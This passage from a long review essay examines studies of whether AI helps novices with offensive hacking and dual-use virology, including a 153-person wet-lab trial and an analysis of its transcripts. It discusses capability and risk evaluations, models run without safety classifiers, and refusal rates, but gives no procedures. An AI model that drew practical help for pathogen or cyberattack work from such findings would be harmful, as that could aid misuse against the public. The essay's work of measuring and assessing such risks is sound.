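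The teams also chose whether to use AI, and the company grouped at least some of them by their final ranking. An average team could rank among the elite because of its agent, so the ranking reflects both the effect of AI and the team's skill. These figures can't show who benefits most in the way a randomised trial can.

### Agents that need little help

The participants in the RAND trial who had AI used it as a chatbot, so they had to carry out its advice themselves. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, later gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets a model run commands on a computer, using the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models available in April 2026. It solved every challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Most human participants had failed the harder challenges with up to eight hours to work on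 them. The researchers gave Claude Code simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when a process got stuck.

Handing the whole job to an agent affects a trial in the same way as copying a model's written plan. If the agent succeeds at a rate $A$ for novices and experts alike, then

$$D = (A - C_{\text{expert}}) - (A - C_{\text{novice}}) = C_{\text{novice}} - C_{\text{expert}}$$

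The agent's ability cancels out, leaving only the gap between novices and experts without AI. We would then learn very little more from a trial with hundreds of participants than from testing the agent alone and running the control groups.

Sperisen and colleagues did not test the agent with novices, and someone would still have to install it and notice when it was stuck. In at least one case, a model saved some time by using an earlier model's progress on the same target. Nobody was defending these systems, either. Still, the results are far better than those of Llama 3 405B, which less than two years earlier could rarely get past the early stages by itself.

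According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks models can complete alone with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with its estimate of eight months the previous November. Task length is measured by how long human experts take, and newer models have since exceeded the projections. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on the two reverse-engineering programs from the trial by Basque and colleagues. Working without a human user, the best three, GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3, scored within one point out of seven of the top human group on both programs. The other six were less consistent, and Doria and colleagues warn that large real-world programs can exceed what a model can process at once.

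Skill probably still matters on harder problems. In the competition that Mitchell describes, the best human team solved all 36 challenges and the best team with AI solved 32, according to Hack The Box. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that 17 of the top 25 teams at a later event used agents, which suggests that strong hackers find them useful. The skills that matter may also be changing. After studying how people misuse its models, Anthropic argues that what separates high-risk from low-risk attackers is "no longer technical skill but orchestration", roughly the ability to direct AI systems through a larger operation.

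To measure how much an expert still adds, researchers would need tasks that an agent cannot finish alone. Sperisen and colleagues recommend including defenders who detect and respond to attacks, although they expect such tests to be much more complicated and expensive.

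## Novices with AI against unaided experts on computer-based biology problems

By the middle of 2025, people with little or no training in biology could use AI models to answer practical virology questions about as well as virologists who had only the internet. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), from the data company Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, found this in a study of 57 novices, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* ("in silico" means on a computer). The novices gained a lot from AI, but the experts didn't have it, so the study can't show which group benefits more. On most of the tests, the best model alone scored higher than the novices did with AI.

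### Participants and tasks

Ten of the novices had backgrounds mostly outside science, such as English, film and psychology. Over two months they answered questions from six test sets, alternating between AI and the internet alone from one question to the next. As in Meta's hacking study, the researchers could compare each person's results with and without AI, but here participants did not always work without AI first.

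The other 47 had a background in science or engineering and could program. Most did one task, either a coding problem or a long virology design problem, and the researchers randomly chose who could use AI for it.

Participants had up to 90 minutes for most multiple-choice questions and up to 13 hours for the design problem. Those with AI could consult several models, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages.

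Zhang and colleagues defined a novice as someone with little or no experience of complex biological experiments, and relied on participants to report their own experience. Not all were complete beginners, since one wrote of drawing on "past wet lab work" and some had experience testing language models or writing prompts for them.

### The size of the gain

Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They also estimate that AI raised accuracy from about 5% to a little over 17%, and 17 divided by 5 is only 3.4. The figures differ because 4.16 is an odds ratio. The odds of a right answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If $p_0$ is the accuracy without AI and $p_1$ the accuracy with it, the odds ratio is

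$$\frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

Accuracies of 5% and 17% give an odds ratio of 3.9, and rounding can explain the remaining difference from the reported figure (4.8% and 17.3% would give 4.15). Odds rise faster than probabilities, so when AI helps, the odds ratio is always larger than the ratio of the accuracies. "About three and a half times as accurate" would have been a fairer description. If we treat the 5% as exact, the confidence interval corresponds to an accuracy with AI between 12% and 27%.

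Both percentages are adjusted estimates. The estimate for novices with AI is lower than their plain averages, which ranged from 25% to 42% on the five multiple-choice sets. The adjusted estimates probably describe a typical question, whereas some easy questions raise the plain averages.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

One of the five multiple-choice sets was the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio made and describes in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. Sixty-eight virologists wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who had written them, and SecureBio kept 322. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

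In the multiple-choice version, people must select every true statement from a list and get no credit for a partly correct answer. With five statements there are 32 possible combinations, so a random guess would be right about 3% of the time. Novices without AI scored 5.1%, which suggests that an hour and a half of searching helped them very little. Novices with AI scored 27.7%.

But SecureBio had also removed any question that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which is sensible in a test of specialist knowledge. The control group, being non-experts themselves, would probably have done better on a more ordinary selection of laboratory problems, and the ratio between the two scores would then have been smaller than 5.4.

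The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT), which SecureBio modelled on the VCT, covers practical work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. AI raised the novices' score on it from 10.4% to 41.3%. This gain is larger than the one on the VCT in percentage points (31 against 23) but smaller as a ratio (4.0 against 5.4).

### How the novices compared with experts

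Four of the test sets had scores from experts, who could use the internet but not AI. Novices with AI beat the experts on three, including the VCT and HPCT. They did worse on the fourth, the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT), which covers common laboratory methods.

| | Experts without AI | Novices with AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 22.2% | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3, on the full test) |
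| HPCT | 31.0% | 41.3% | 41.1% (average of models) |
| MBCT | 32.5% | 25.3% | 49.2% (best model) |

The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. More time might have helped the experts, so the comparison partly reflects the time limits. The question sets also differed. The novices worked on 60 questions from the VCT, while SecureBio gave each virologist a selection from their own areas of expertise.

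The differences are also not very precise. If two novices answered each of the 60 VCT questions with AI, the standard error of their score is about 4 points, and if only one did, it is about 6. The novices' lead of 5.5 points over the experts is only about one standard error, even before allowing for uncertainty in the experts' score. Their lead on the HPCT is somewhat clearer, while the experts' lead on the MBCT is between one and one and a half standard errors. It seems safe to say that AI brought the novices roughly up to the experts' unaided level, but not that it took them past it.

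To match the novices' 22.6-point gain on the VCT, experts with AI would have needed to score 44.8%. That is almost exactly what o3 scored alone, so experts who copied its answers would have gained about as much as the novices. They would have gained more if they had also corrected some of its mistakes, and less if they had often rejected its correct answers.

On the HPCT, the experts would have needed to score 61.9% to gain as many points as the novices, which is far above the average model's score, so an equal gain looks less likely on that test. If gains are measured as ratios, the experts could not have matched the novices on either test, because multiplying 22.2% by 5.4, or 31.0% by 4.0, gives more than 100%.

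### Criticisms of the study

*Novice Uplift?*, a blog post drafted with the help of chatbots, argues that the evidence doesn't fully support the headline. One of its complaints is that an accuracy of 17% is still low. This is misleading as a description of what novices can do, since even virologists scored only 22% on the VCT without AI, and someone can score low on such a test and still have useful knowledge. However, someone who gets one question in four right would still make many mistakes in a long project, as would most experts working alone from memory and web searches.

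The post also objects to the small and uneven cohorts. Every multiple-choice result comes from the same ten people. If we treat the answers as independent, their gain on the VCT is about 3.5 standard errors even if only one person answered each question in each condition, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But ten people, some of them practised at testing language models, can't represent everyone without training in biology. They also knew when they had AI, and they were paid by the hour with no bonus for right answers. The pay arrangement gave them little reason to cheat, but perhaps also little reason to persist with a hard question when they had only a search engine.

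The third complaint is that only the long design problem was really relevant to misuse, and that it gave the least clear result. It did give the least clear result. Among only 15 participants, those without AI scored 58.2% and those with AI scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers had also accidentally left part of the task out of the instructions. In its summary of the study, Scale AI says the largest gaps appeared on longer, more complex tasks, but the longest task showed no gain from AI.

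Zhang and colleagues suspect that AI made no difference because they had given everyone the key scientific paper, so nobody had to search for it. If so, much of AI's benefit on other tasks may have come from finding and condensing the right sources. A third group with neither AI nor the paper could have tested this. AI raised scores on one of the shorter coding tasks from 16.7% to 77.8%, but nobody in either group scored above zero on another.

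The first half of the complaint is mistaken. According to SecureBio, the VCT specifically targets methods that can be used for harm as well as good, though it leaves out the most hazardous material. The HPCT's questions are even closer to misuse, and one model refused more than 90% of them. Overall, 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no sign in their notes of difficulty with safeguards.

### Why the models did better alone

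Other models besides o3 also did better alone on the VCT than the novices did with AI. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tally of test scores, lists 37% for o4-mini and 31% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were also available to the novices. The comparison is rough because the novices answered only some of the questions, but it suggests that they would have done at least as well by pasting each question into any one of these models and copying the answer.

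The HPCT and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, are two apparent exceptions. On the HPCT, novices with AI matched the average model, but refusals may have lowered that average. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 27.8%, compared with 21.1% for the best model. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that working back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on more open-ended problems. But this is weak evidence, because the comparison used only 18 questions, of which novices with AI got about five right and the best model about four. The researchers also stopped using the exam early because some participants had found questions from it online.

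The novices probably scored lower partly because they did not always ask a model the question they had to answer. About a fifth of the participants with AI never mentioned asking a model for the answer directly. One described having a model write out a procedure and then comparing it with the answer choices. This can be a good way to learn, but it leaves the novice to do the hardest step, which is deciding which choices fit the procedure.

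Others overrode the models. In their notes, 83% of participants with AI mentioned checking what a model had told them, and those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Checking works less well when the checker knows much less than the source. The scoring also makes overriding a model risky, because on a question with five statements, any change to a correct answer makes it wrong, and a change to a wrong answer usually leaves it wrong. Someone who started with Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers, changed about a quarter of the correct ones and fixed none of the wrong ones would fall from 37.6% to 27.7%.

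Novices also had trouble judging which answers to trust. About half expressed uncertainty when they compared different models' answers. One participant saw two models contradict each other and had to do outside research to decide between them. When participants said they were 100% confident, those with AI were right only about 45% of the time, and those without AI only about 35%. Experts might be better at spotting bad answers, but judging by the virologists' scores on the VCT, they might also overrule good ones.

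Which kind of help raised the novices' scores is less clear. They most often chose explanations of concepts (35%) or finding information (25%) as the most useful help, and only 12% chose spotting errors. Zhang and colleagues think error correction may have mattered more than participants realised, because they estimate that AI increased the share of written responses reporting a major correction by 37 percentage points. But the confidence interval runs from 6 to 67 points, and only 17% of participants with AI ever reported such a correction, compared with 10% of those without. An AI system also classified the responses. The estimate is therefore weak evidence that error correction mattered more than participants thought.

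### The same gap in medicine

A much larger trial found a similar gap between how well models perform alone and how well people perform with them. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people ten medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they liked. The models alone identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in only about a third, no better than the control group.

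The researchers read 30 of the conversations. According to a summary of the trial in Nature Asia (2026), participants often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information.

In both studies people did worse than the models they were using, but only the biology novices did much better than their control group. One likely reason is that ordinary sources are quite good for common medical complaints, whereas SecureBio designed its questions so that a web search would not answer them. The medical trial also used older models, and its participants were members of the public with no particular experience of AI.

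Another likely reason is that the medical participants had to describe the problem themselves, deciding which details of a scenario to mention. The biology novices received a complete question written by a specialist, with the relevant observations already picked out and the possible answers listed. They could paste it into a chat window without understanding it.

A novice whose own experiment has failed must notice and describe the problem before asking a model about it. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions takes some expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and the models themselves can bring a beginner to the point where they need that kind of advice. That may be true, but Zhang and colleagues did not test it, because the question writers had already identified and described the problems.

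This also matters when comparing the study with the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, in which 5.2% of novices with AI and 6.6% of those without it completed the full set of tasks. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on the two studies, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. The written test scores fit that conclusion, but the tests spared everyone the mental barriers of noticing and describing a problem.

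## Novices in the laboratory: the eight-week trial and the study of its transcripts

Researchers have tested whether AI helps novices do hands-on laboratory work, first in a pilot with ten people at Los Alamos National Laboratory and then in an eight-week trial with 153 people. The pilot was too small to show whether AI helped. In the larger trial, novices with AI were no more likely to finish all the core tasks than novices with only the internet, although they probably got somewhat further. A later study of the trial's transcripts and notebooks found that many novices with AI had worked from a wrong plan and that the models often gave bad advice. Lack of manual skill was therefore probably not the only obstacle, and newer models might help more.

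### The Los Alamos pilot

Romero-Severson and colleagues randomly divided ten employees without laboratory experience into two groups of five. Both groups could use the internet, and one could also use OpenAI's o1. The task was a common three-day procedure for getting harmless bacteria to produce a particular protein. Everyone received the same materials and description of the goal, worked alone under observation, and could make two attempts.

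| | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Finished, and a laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The three-to-one split is weak evidence that o1 helped. If o1 had made no difference, and the same four people would have finished in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. The other two rows are even weaker evidence. Seven people finished within two attempts, and because seven is an odd number, one group had to have more of them than the other.

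With five people in each group, the result would have been statistically significant only if at least four more people had finished with o1 than without it. Even if o1 raised a novice's chance of finishing from 20% to 60%, a very large effect, a trial of this size would give a significant result only about one time in seven.

The experts in the room also helped anyone who got stuck. Sometimes they helped a participant write another prompt, which would make o1 look more useful than it is to someone working alone. Helping people in the control group would make o1 look less useful. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the control group's fairly high success rate as the true rate.

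The pilot was more useful for observing how people worked. Participants complained that o1's answers were too detailed, and they lost time searching them for the part they needed.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that such studies should place less emphasis on statistical significance and mainly describe how AI changes people's work, for example by recording the number and type of mistakes at each stage. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation for formal statistical tests to make sense. This argument is only partly convincing, because large differences between people are normally a reason to recruit more of them, and someone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know whether it made a difference at all.

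Their suggested study size is also rather loose. If a determined attacker has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure, they recommend at least 100 people with AI, so that the study can detect successes that happen about 1% of the time. But a group of 100 would still contain no such success about 37% of the time.

### How the eight-week trial worked

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues report a trial that ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Most of the researchers work at Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology. The 153 participants had at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. They averaged about 5 on a questionnaire about laboratory experience scored from 0 to 30.

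The participants were novices in the laboratory, but they were not representative of the public. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences. The 127 who took a test of nonverbal reasoning averaged about 115, against a population average of 100.

Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to have access to AI and the other 76 to have only the internet. The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the trial, so participants could use them only in the last weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests.

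The control group worked on devices that blocked AI tools. In a survey at the end, four of the 76 admitted to using AI tools once or occasionally, and excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

The trial had five tasks, all with harmless materials. Participants warmed up by measuring small volumes of liquid accurately. The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The last task was measuring an amount of RNA. The core tasks stand in for the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but Hong and colleagues deliberately chose materials that did not connect into a single working procedure.

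Participants received a goal and a criterion for success, but no instructions. They had to work out which procedure to follow, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and learn to use the equipment. They had 39 four-hour sessions (156 hours) and could try each task as often as they liked. They earned hourly pay and a bonus for finishing, so unlike the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues, they had a financial reason to persist.

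Participants knew whether they had AI, but the people who assessed their work did not. Two couriers who took no part in the grading collected the samples under code numbers and mixed the two groups' samples together. Instruments measured most of the outcomes, so the results depended much less on graders' judgement than they would in a trial of written plans.

The trial was in some ways easier than what an attacker would face, because Active Site supplied a full laboratory and all the materials and simplified the DNA task. But participants also couldn't study between sessions or ask anyone for advice, and they had to stop after eight weeks, which made it harder. It isn't obvious whether novices would do better or worse outside the trial.

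### The main result

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had registered this in advance as the main outcome. The P-value is 0.759, so this comparison gives no sign that AI helped people finish.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better, or from 0.24 to 2.62 as a ratio. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a gain of 10 or 15 points, but it doesn't rule out AI doubling a novice's small chance of finishing.

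Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as not having finished, which keeps the two groups comparable. The result is nearly identical among just the 128 people who attended regularly, 64 in each group.

### Why so few people finished

To finish, someone had to succeed at three tasks, two of which turned out to be very hard. Participants could attempt the virus task only after succeeding with the cells, so we can write the completion rate as a product:

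$$P(\text{all}) = P(\text{cells}) \times P(\text{virus, given cells}) \times P(\text{DNA, given both})$$

The success rates for the separate tasks imply the following numbers of people:

$$\text{Internet only: } \tfrac{42}{76} \times \tfrac{9}{42} \times \tfrac{5}{9} = \tfrac{5}{76}$$

$$\text{With AI: } \tfrac{53}{77} \times \tfrac{14}{53} \times \tfrac{4}{14} = \tfrac{4}{77}$$

More people in the AI group than in the control group succeeded at the cell task, and 14 against 9 succeeded at both the cell and virus tasks. Of these, 4 in the AI group and 5 in the control group also succeeded at the DNA task, which put the AI group behind. If two more of the 14 had succeeded, the AI group would have led by six to five. The trial's main result therefore depends on how 23 of its 153 participants did at the DNA task.

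Active Site makes the same point in its summary of the trial, describing the overall chance of success as the product of the chances for each task. However, multiplying each group's success rates on the three tasks would give about 1% without AI and 2% with it, well below the actual results. People who were good at one task tended to be good at the others.

Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish. Their pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% would finish without AI and 40.4% with it, and 150 people would have been enough to detect that difference. Their estimate of the control group's success rate was close for growing cells (53% expected, 55% actual) but much too high for the DNA task (58.5% expected, 18% actual) and the virus task (42% expected, 12% actual).

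Given these low success rates, they calculate that the trial had a 36% chance of a significant result if AI doubled the odds of finishing, and a 73% chance if it tripled them. Doubling the odds would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, and the trial would probably have missed an effect of that size.

### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, experts in the field and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) expected completion rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it.

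Their estimate for the control group was not clearly wrong. Five of the 76 participants in that group finished, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 14%. But the interval for the AI group is about 2% to 13%, so their estimate of 27% for that group was much too high.

Whether the trial refutes their prediction about uplift depends on whether uplift is measured as a difference or a ratio. The gain they predicted, 15 percentage points, is well outside the confidence interval for the difference, but their prediction that AI would multiply the completion rate by 2.25 is within the interval for the ratio.

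METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, reports that the result surprised most of the forecasters and that several lowered their estimates of current risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, since the absolute gain affects how many more novices could do this work. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasts of biological risk also moved closer together after respondents saw the results and one another's estimates.

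### Results task by task

| Task | Internet only | With AI | Ratio | One-sided P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.33 |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.06 |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.19 |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.29 |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest gain was in growing cells, where the AI group also needed fewer attempts. Half of the AI group had succeeded after about 31 days, and half of the control group after about 45. Among people who attended regularly, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without it (P = 0.025).

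That last figure deserves some caution, because Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Still, the higher success rate, shorter time and fewer attempts all suggest that AI helped people grow cells.

It is surprising that a chatbot would do best on growing cells, which depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy. Biologists usually learn these skills from someone in the same laboratory. Growing cells was also one of the easier tasks without AI. Assembling DNA includes a good deal of planning that people can do on a computer, yet AI did not improve the success rate on that task.

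Hong and colleagues combined the five tasks in one statistical model. It assumes that AI's effects on different tasks are related, so an erratic result on one task is pulled towards the average of the others. It also allows for some participants being more able overall. For a new task of the same general kind, they estimated that AI multiplies the success rate by about 1.4 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 85% probability that it helps at all. For finishing the core tasks, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

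These are probably the best single estimates from the trial, but Hong and colleagues decided on this analysis only after seeing how few people had finished. The factor of 1.4 would raise the virus task from 12% to 17%, but it can't apply to every task, because it would raise the warm-up from 78% to more than 100%.

Hong and colleagues also checked whether AI's effect on the cell-growing task varied with earlier laboratory experience. More experienced participants appeared to gain less, but the difference was far from significant (P = 0.27). Nearly everyone had very little experience, so we can infer little from this about how an actual biologist would have done.

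### Progress through the intermediate steps

Counting only completed tasks treats someone who nearly finishes the same as someone who never starts, so Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI group was ahead on 21 steps and behind only on the final step of the DNA task.

AI's lead in 21 of 22 comparisons is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also reached the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. A model that accounts for this by using the furthest step each person reached still gives a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

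AI seems to have helped partly by getting people started. More people with AI began each task, and in the DNA task they submitted their first request for materials sooner. However, they requested the correct materials at about the same rate as the control group. Similarly, in the RAND trial of hacking tasks, AI helped novices most on the first questions of each attack.

How much these gains matter depends on why people stopped. If most ran out of time, a faster start could mean more successes over six months than over eight weeks. Extra time would help much less if they were stuck on a problem that neither they nor the model could solve.

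### How the novices used the models

Participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and searched the web less than the control group did. But individual use over the eight weeks ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments companies use to measure a model's text).

Forty per cent of the novices with access to AI apparently never uploaded an image, although a photograph is often the easiest way to show a model what has gone wrong. The true figure may be lower, because Hong and colleagues could count uploads to OpenAI's and Google's models but not to Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of the tokens.

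Heavier users of AI were not clearly more successful. For growing cells, an increase of one standard deviation in a person's AI use was associated with 1.39 times the odds of success, but the confidence interval runs from 0.71 to 2.73. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more use brings more benefit. This evidence is weak because the interval is consistent with quite a strong relationship. People also ask more questions when they are struggling, which could hide a real benefit.

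Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This makes sense for manual work, because a video can show how to hold an instrument, how fast to move and what healthy cells look like, whereas a chatbot mostly has to describe these things. The control group therefore already had a very good source of instruction, which left less for AI to add.

Between the second and eighth weeks, the novices with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while the control group became more convinced that it would have helped them. The two groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so the AI users' disappointment probably had more to do with the models than with the tasks.

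Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for why models that do so well on biology tests helped novices so little. The novices may not have known enough to ask good questions and recognise bad answers, or they may have been inexperienced at using AI, in which case more than four hours of training would have helped. Either could explain the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them, which also appeared when novices answered virology questions on a computer. But both explanations depend on the models being able to give good advice. Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, told the press that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong", according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*.

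### What the notebooks and transcripts revealed

On 6 November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, researchers from SecureBio and RAND, published a closer look at these mistakes, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* The team reconstructed what participants had done and when, and compared this with their conversations with the models.

They started with the part of the DNA task that people do on a computer. Before going to the bench, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them. The team picked this step because nobody could succeed without getting it right, a model with enough information should have been able to help, and the laboratory notebooks made it easy to check.

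Sixty of the 77 novices with AI asked for materials, and the original analysis recorded 56 of the 60 as having asked for the correct ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, so it at first looked as though people knew what to do but lacked the skill to do it.

But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA, with the correct ones somewhere among them. The notebooks showed that they had often then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues reclassified everyone by what they had actually used in their last attempt:

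| Outcome of the DNA task in the AI group | People |
|---|---|
| Never asked for materials | 17 |
| Used the wrong pieces | 27 |
| Used the right pieces but the wrong method | 4 |
| Used the right pieces and method, but failed | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 |
| Total | 77 |

Of the 48 people who asked for materials and failed, 31 had a plan that could not have worked, however skilled they were in the lab. Only 29 people started lab work with a workable plan, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. In the original figures, the success rate was 12 out of 56, or 21%.

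Rodriguez and colleagues describe 41% as an upper estimate of success at the bench, which is sensible because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful or more able in general. Those with a wrong plan might have failed even with a correct one, perhaps more often than the others.

The team also found that the models often gave incorrect advice, including the wrong pieces and the wrong method. Hong and colleagues had noticed this too, and reported that the models were much better at step-by-step instructions for growing cells than at working with DNA sequences. Someone without training can't spot a wrong answer about a sequence by looking at it. They may discover the mistake only days later, when the experiment fails, and then blame their own technique.

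A wrong plan doesn't prove that a model gave wrong advice. The participant might have left out information the model needed, ignored a correct answer, or made the choice without asking. The table also covers only the AI group. Finding out whether the models made planning better or worse than web search did would require classifying the control group's notebooks in the same way.

If the 31 people with wrong plans had started with workable ones and succeeded at the same 41% rate, the AI group would have had roughly 13 more successes, for a total of about 25. Its success rate on the DNA task would have risen from 16% to about 32%, compared with 18% for the control group. The assumption is generous, but this rough estimate suggests that bad planning could have hidden a substantial benefit from AI on this task.

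The effect on the main result would be smaller. Four of the 12 people who succeeded at the DNA task also completed the other core tasks. If the same share of the 25 had done so, about eight people with AI would have finished, compared with five without it. With groups of this size, that difference would still not have been significant, so even much better advice on the DNA task might not have changed the trial's main finding.

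Some novices clearly lacked practical skill, since 17 failed with a workable plan, but more failed with a plan that was wrong from the start. These findings weaken the simplest reading of the trial, which is that AI can supply the knowledge but novices lack the practical skill to use it. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue more generally that inexperience in the laboratory is a weak protection against misuse.

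### Whether newer models would help more

Wrong advice is easier to fix than a lack of practice, because a company can release a more accurate model, whereas teaching manual skills through text is difficult. The transcript analysis therefore gives a specific reason to think the 2025 results may be out of date.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the important mistakes their study found, including recommending the wrong pieces of DNA and the wrong method. They also report that models from mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much worse than the 2026 models do. This second finding may matter more for novices, whose questions tend to be less precise.

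Newer models also do better on other tests. According to Hindustan Times, the latest models score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test by themselves, compared with 43.8% for o3, one of the models trial participants used. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also from November 2026, introduces 100 routine laboratory tasks in which AI agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, although the models still have weaknesses.

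But testing a newer model on the kinds of question that earlier novices asked doesn't show how well a novice would do with that model. A better first answer leads to different follow-up questions and a different experiment the next day, which the old transcripts don't contain. A novice might also reject a correct answer, as some participants in the study by Zhang and colleagues did.

The DNA decision is also a favourable case for newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues chose it partly because they expected models to be good at it, and anyone can check the answer. Many laboratory problems are less clear-cut. Better advice about DNA would not help the 17 people who never asked for materials, unless it also got them started, and it might not help much with those who had a workable plan but failed to carry it out in the laboratory.

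Finally, the participants in 2025 used models without safety classifiers. A company may block the same questions in the version it sells, so a new trial of that version could find a smaller effect than the ordinary 2025 product would have had, even if the underlying model is much better.

It seems more likely than not that novices with a 2026 model would do better on the DNA task than those in 2025 did. It is much harder to say how many more would finish all the core tasks.

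### Repeating the trial

Active Site says it is committed to repeating the study as models and users change, but as of early November 2026, no group appears to have published a repeat with newer models.

A repeat of the same size could detect only a large effect. If the control group again finished 6.6% of the time, a trial with about 75 people per group would have a better than 80% chance of detecting a gain of 15 percentage points. To have the same chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 250 people per group. They could use fewer participants by relying more on intermediate steps, but they would learn less about whether novices can complete the work.

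METR has published lessons from the trial, written by one of the trial's senior authors. The whole project cost $1.9 million, or about $12,000 per participant. This is comparable to the cost of a major biology benchmark. METR estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million and that another widely used set of questions cost $2.9 million. Staffing was a bigger obstacle than money, because four people had to work on the trial for over a year. Once researchers have recruited the participants, adding another model costs relatively little.

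Timing is a more serious problem, because companies usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while this trial was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials about every six months to check whether the quicker tests that companies run before each release are still reliable. If a trial showed that a model was more dangerous than expected, the company could strengthen its safeguards.

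This works only if a company can still change the model after release. It can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Even for other models, the proposal would mean several months of possibly higher risk, which METR considers tolerable if misuse is unlikely. METR also recommends that companies develop safeguards before a trial shows they need them, because good ones take months to build.

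METR cautions that such trials can underestimate AI's eventual effect. Participants may need longer than eight weeks to learn to use AI well, and other people may later build tools that make a model more useful than it was during the trial. But participants also work in an equipped laboratory with supplied materials, and success there may not carry over to less favourable conditions.

The trial also tested only whether AI lets novices do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't. METR thinks it will be substantially harder to study experts, for example by testing whether AI helps a skilled team design something new. Experts are harder to recruit, and success is difficult to define when nobody has done the task before. METR recommends that researchers start piloting such studies now.

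## Anthropic's trials of written plans, from untrained participants to doctoral biologists

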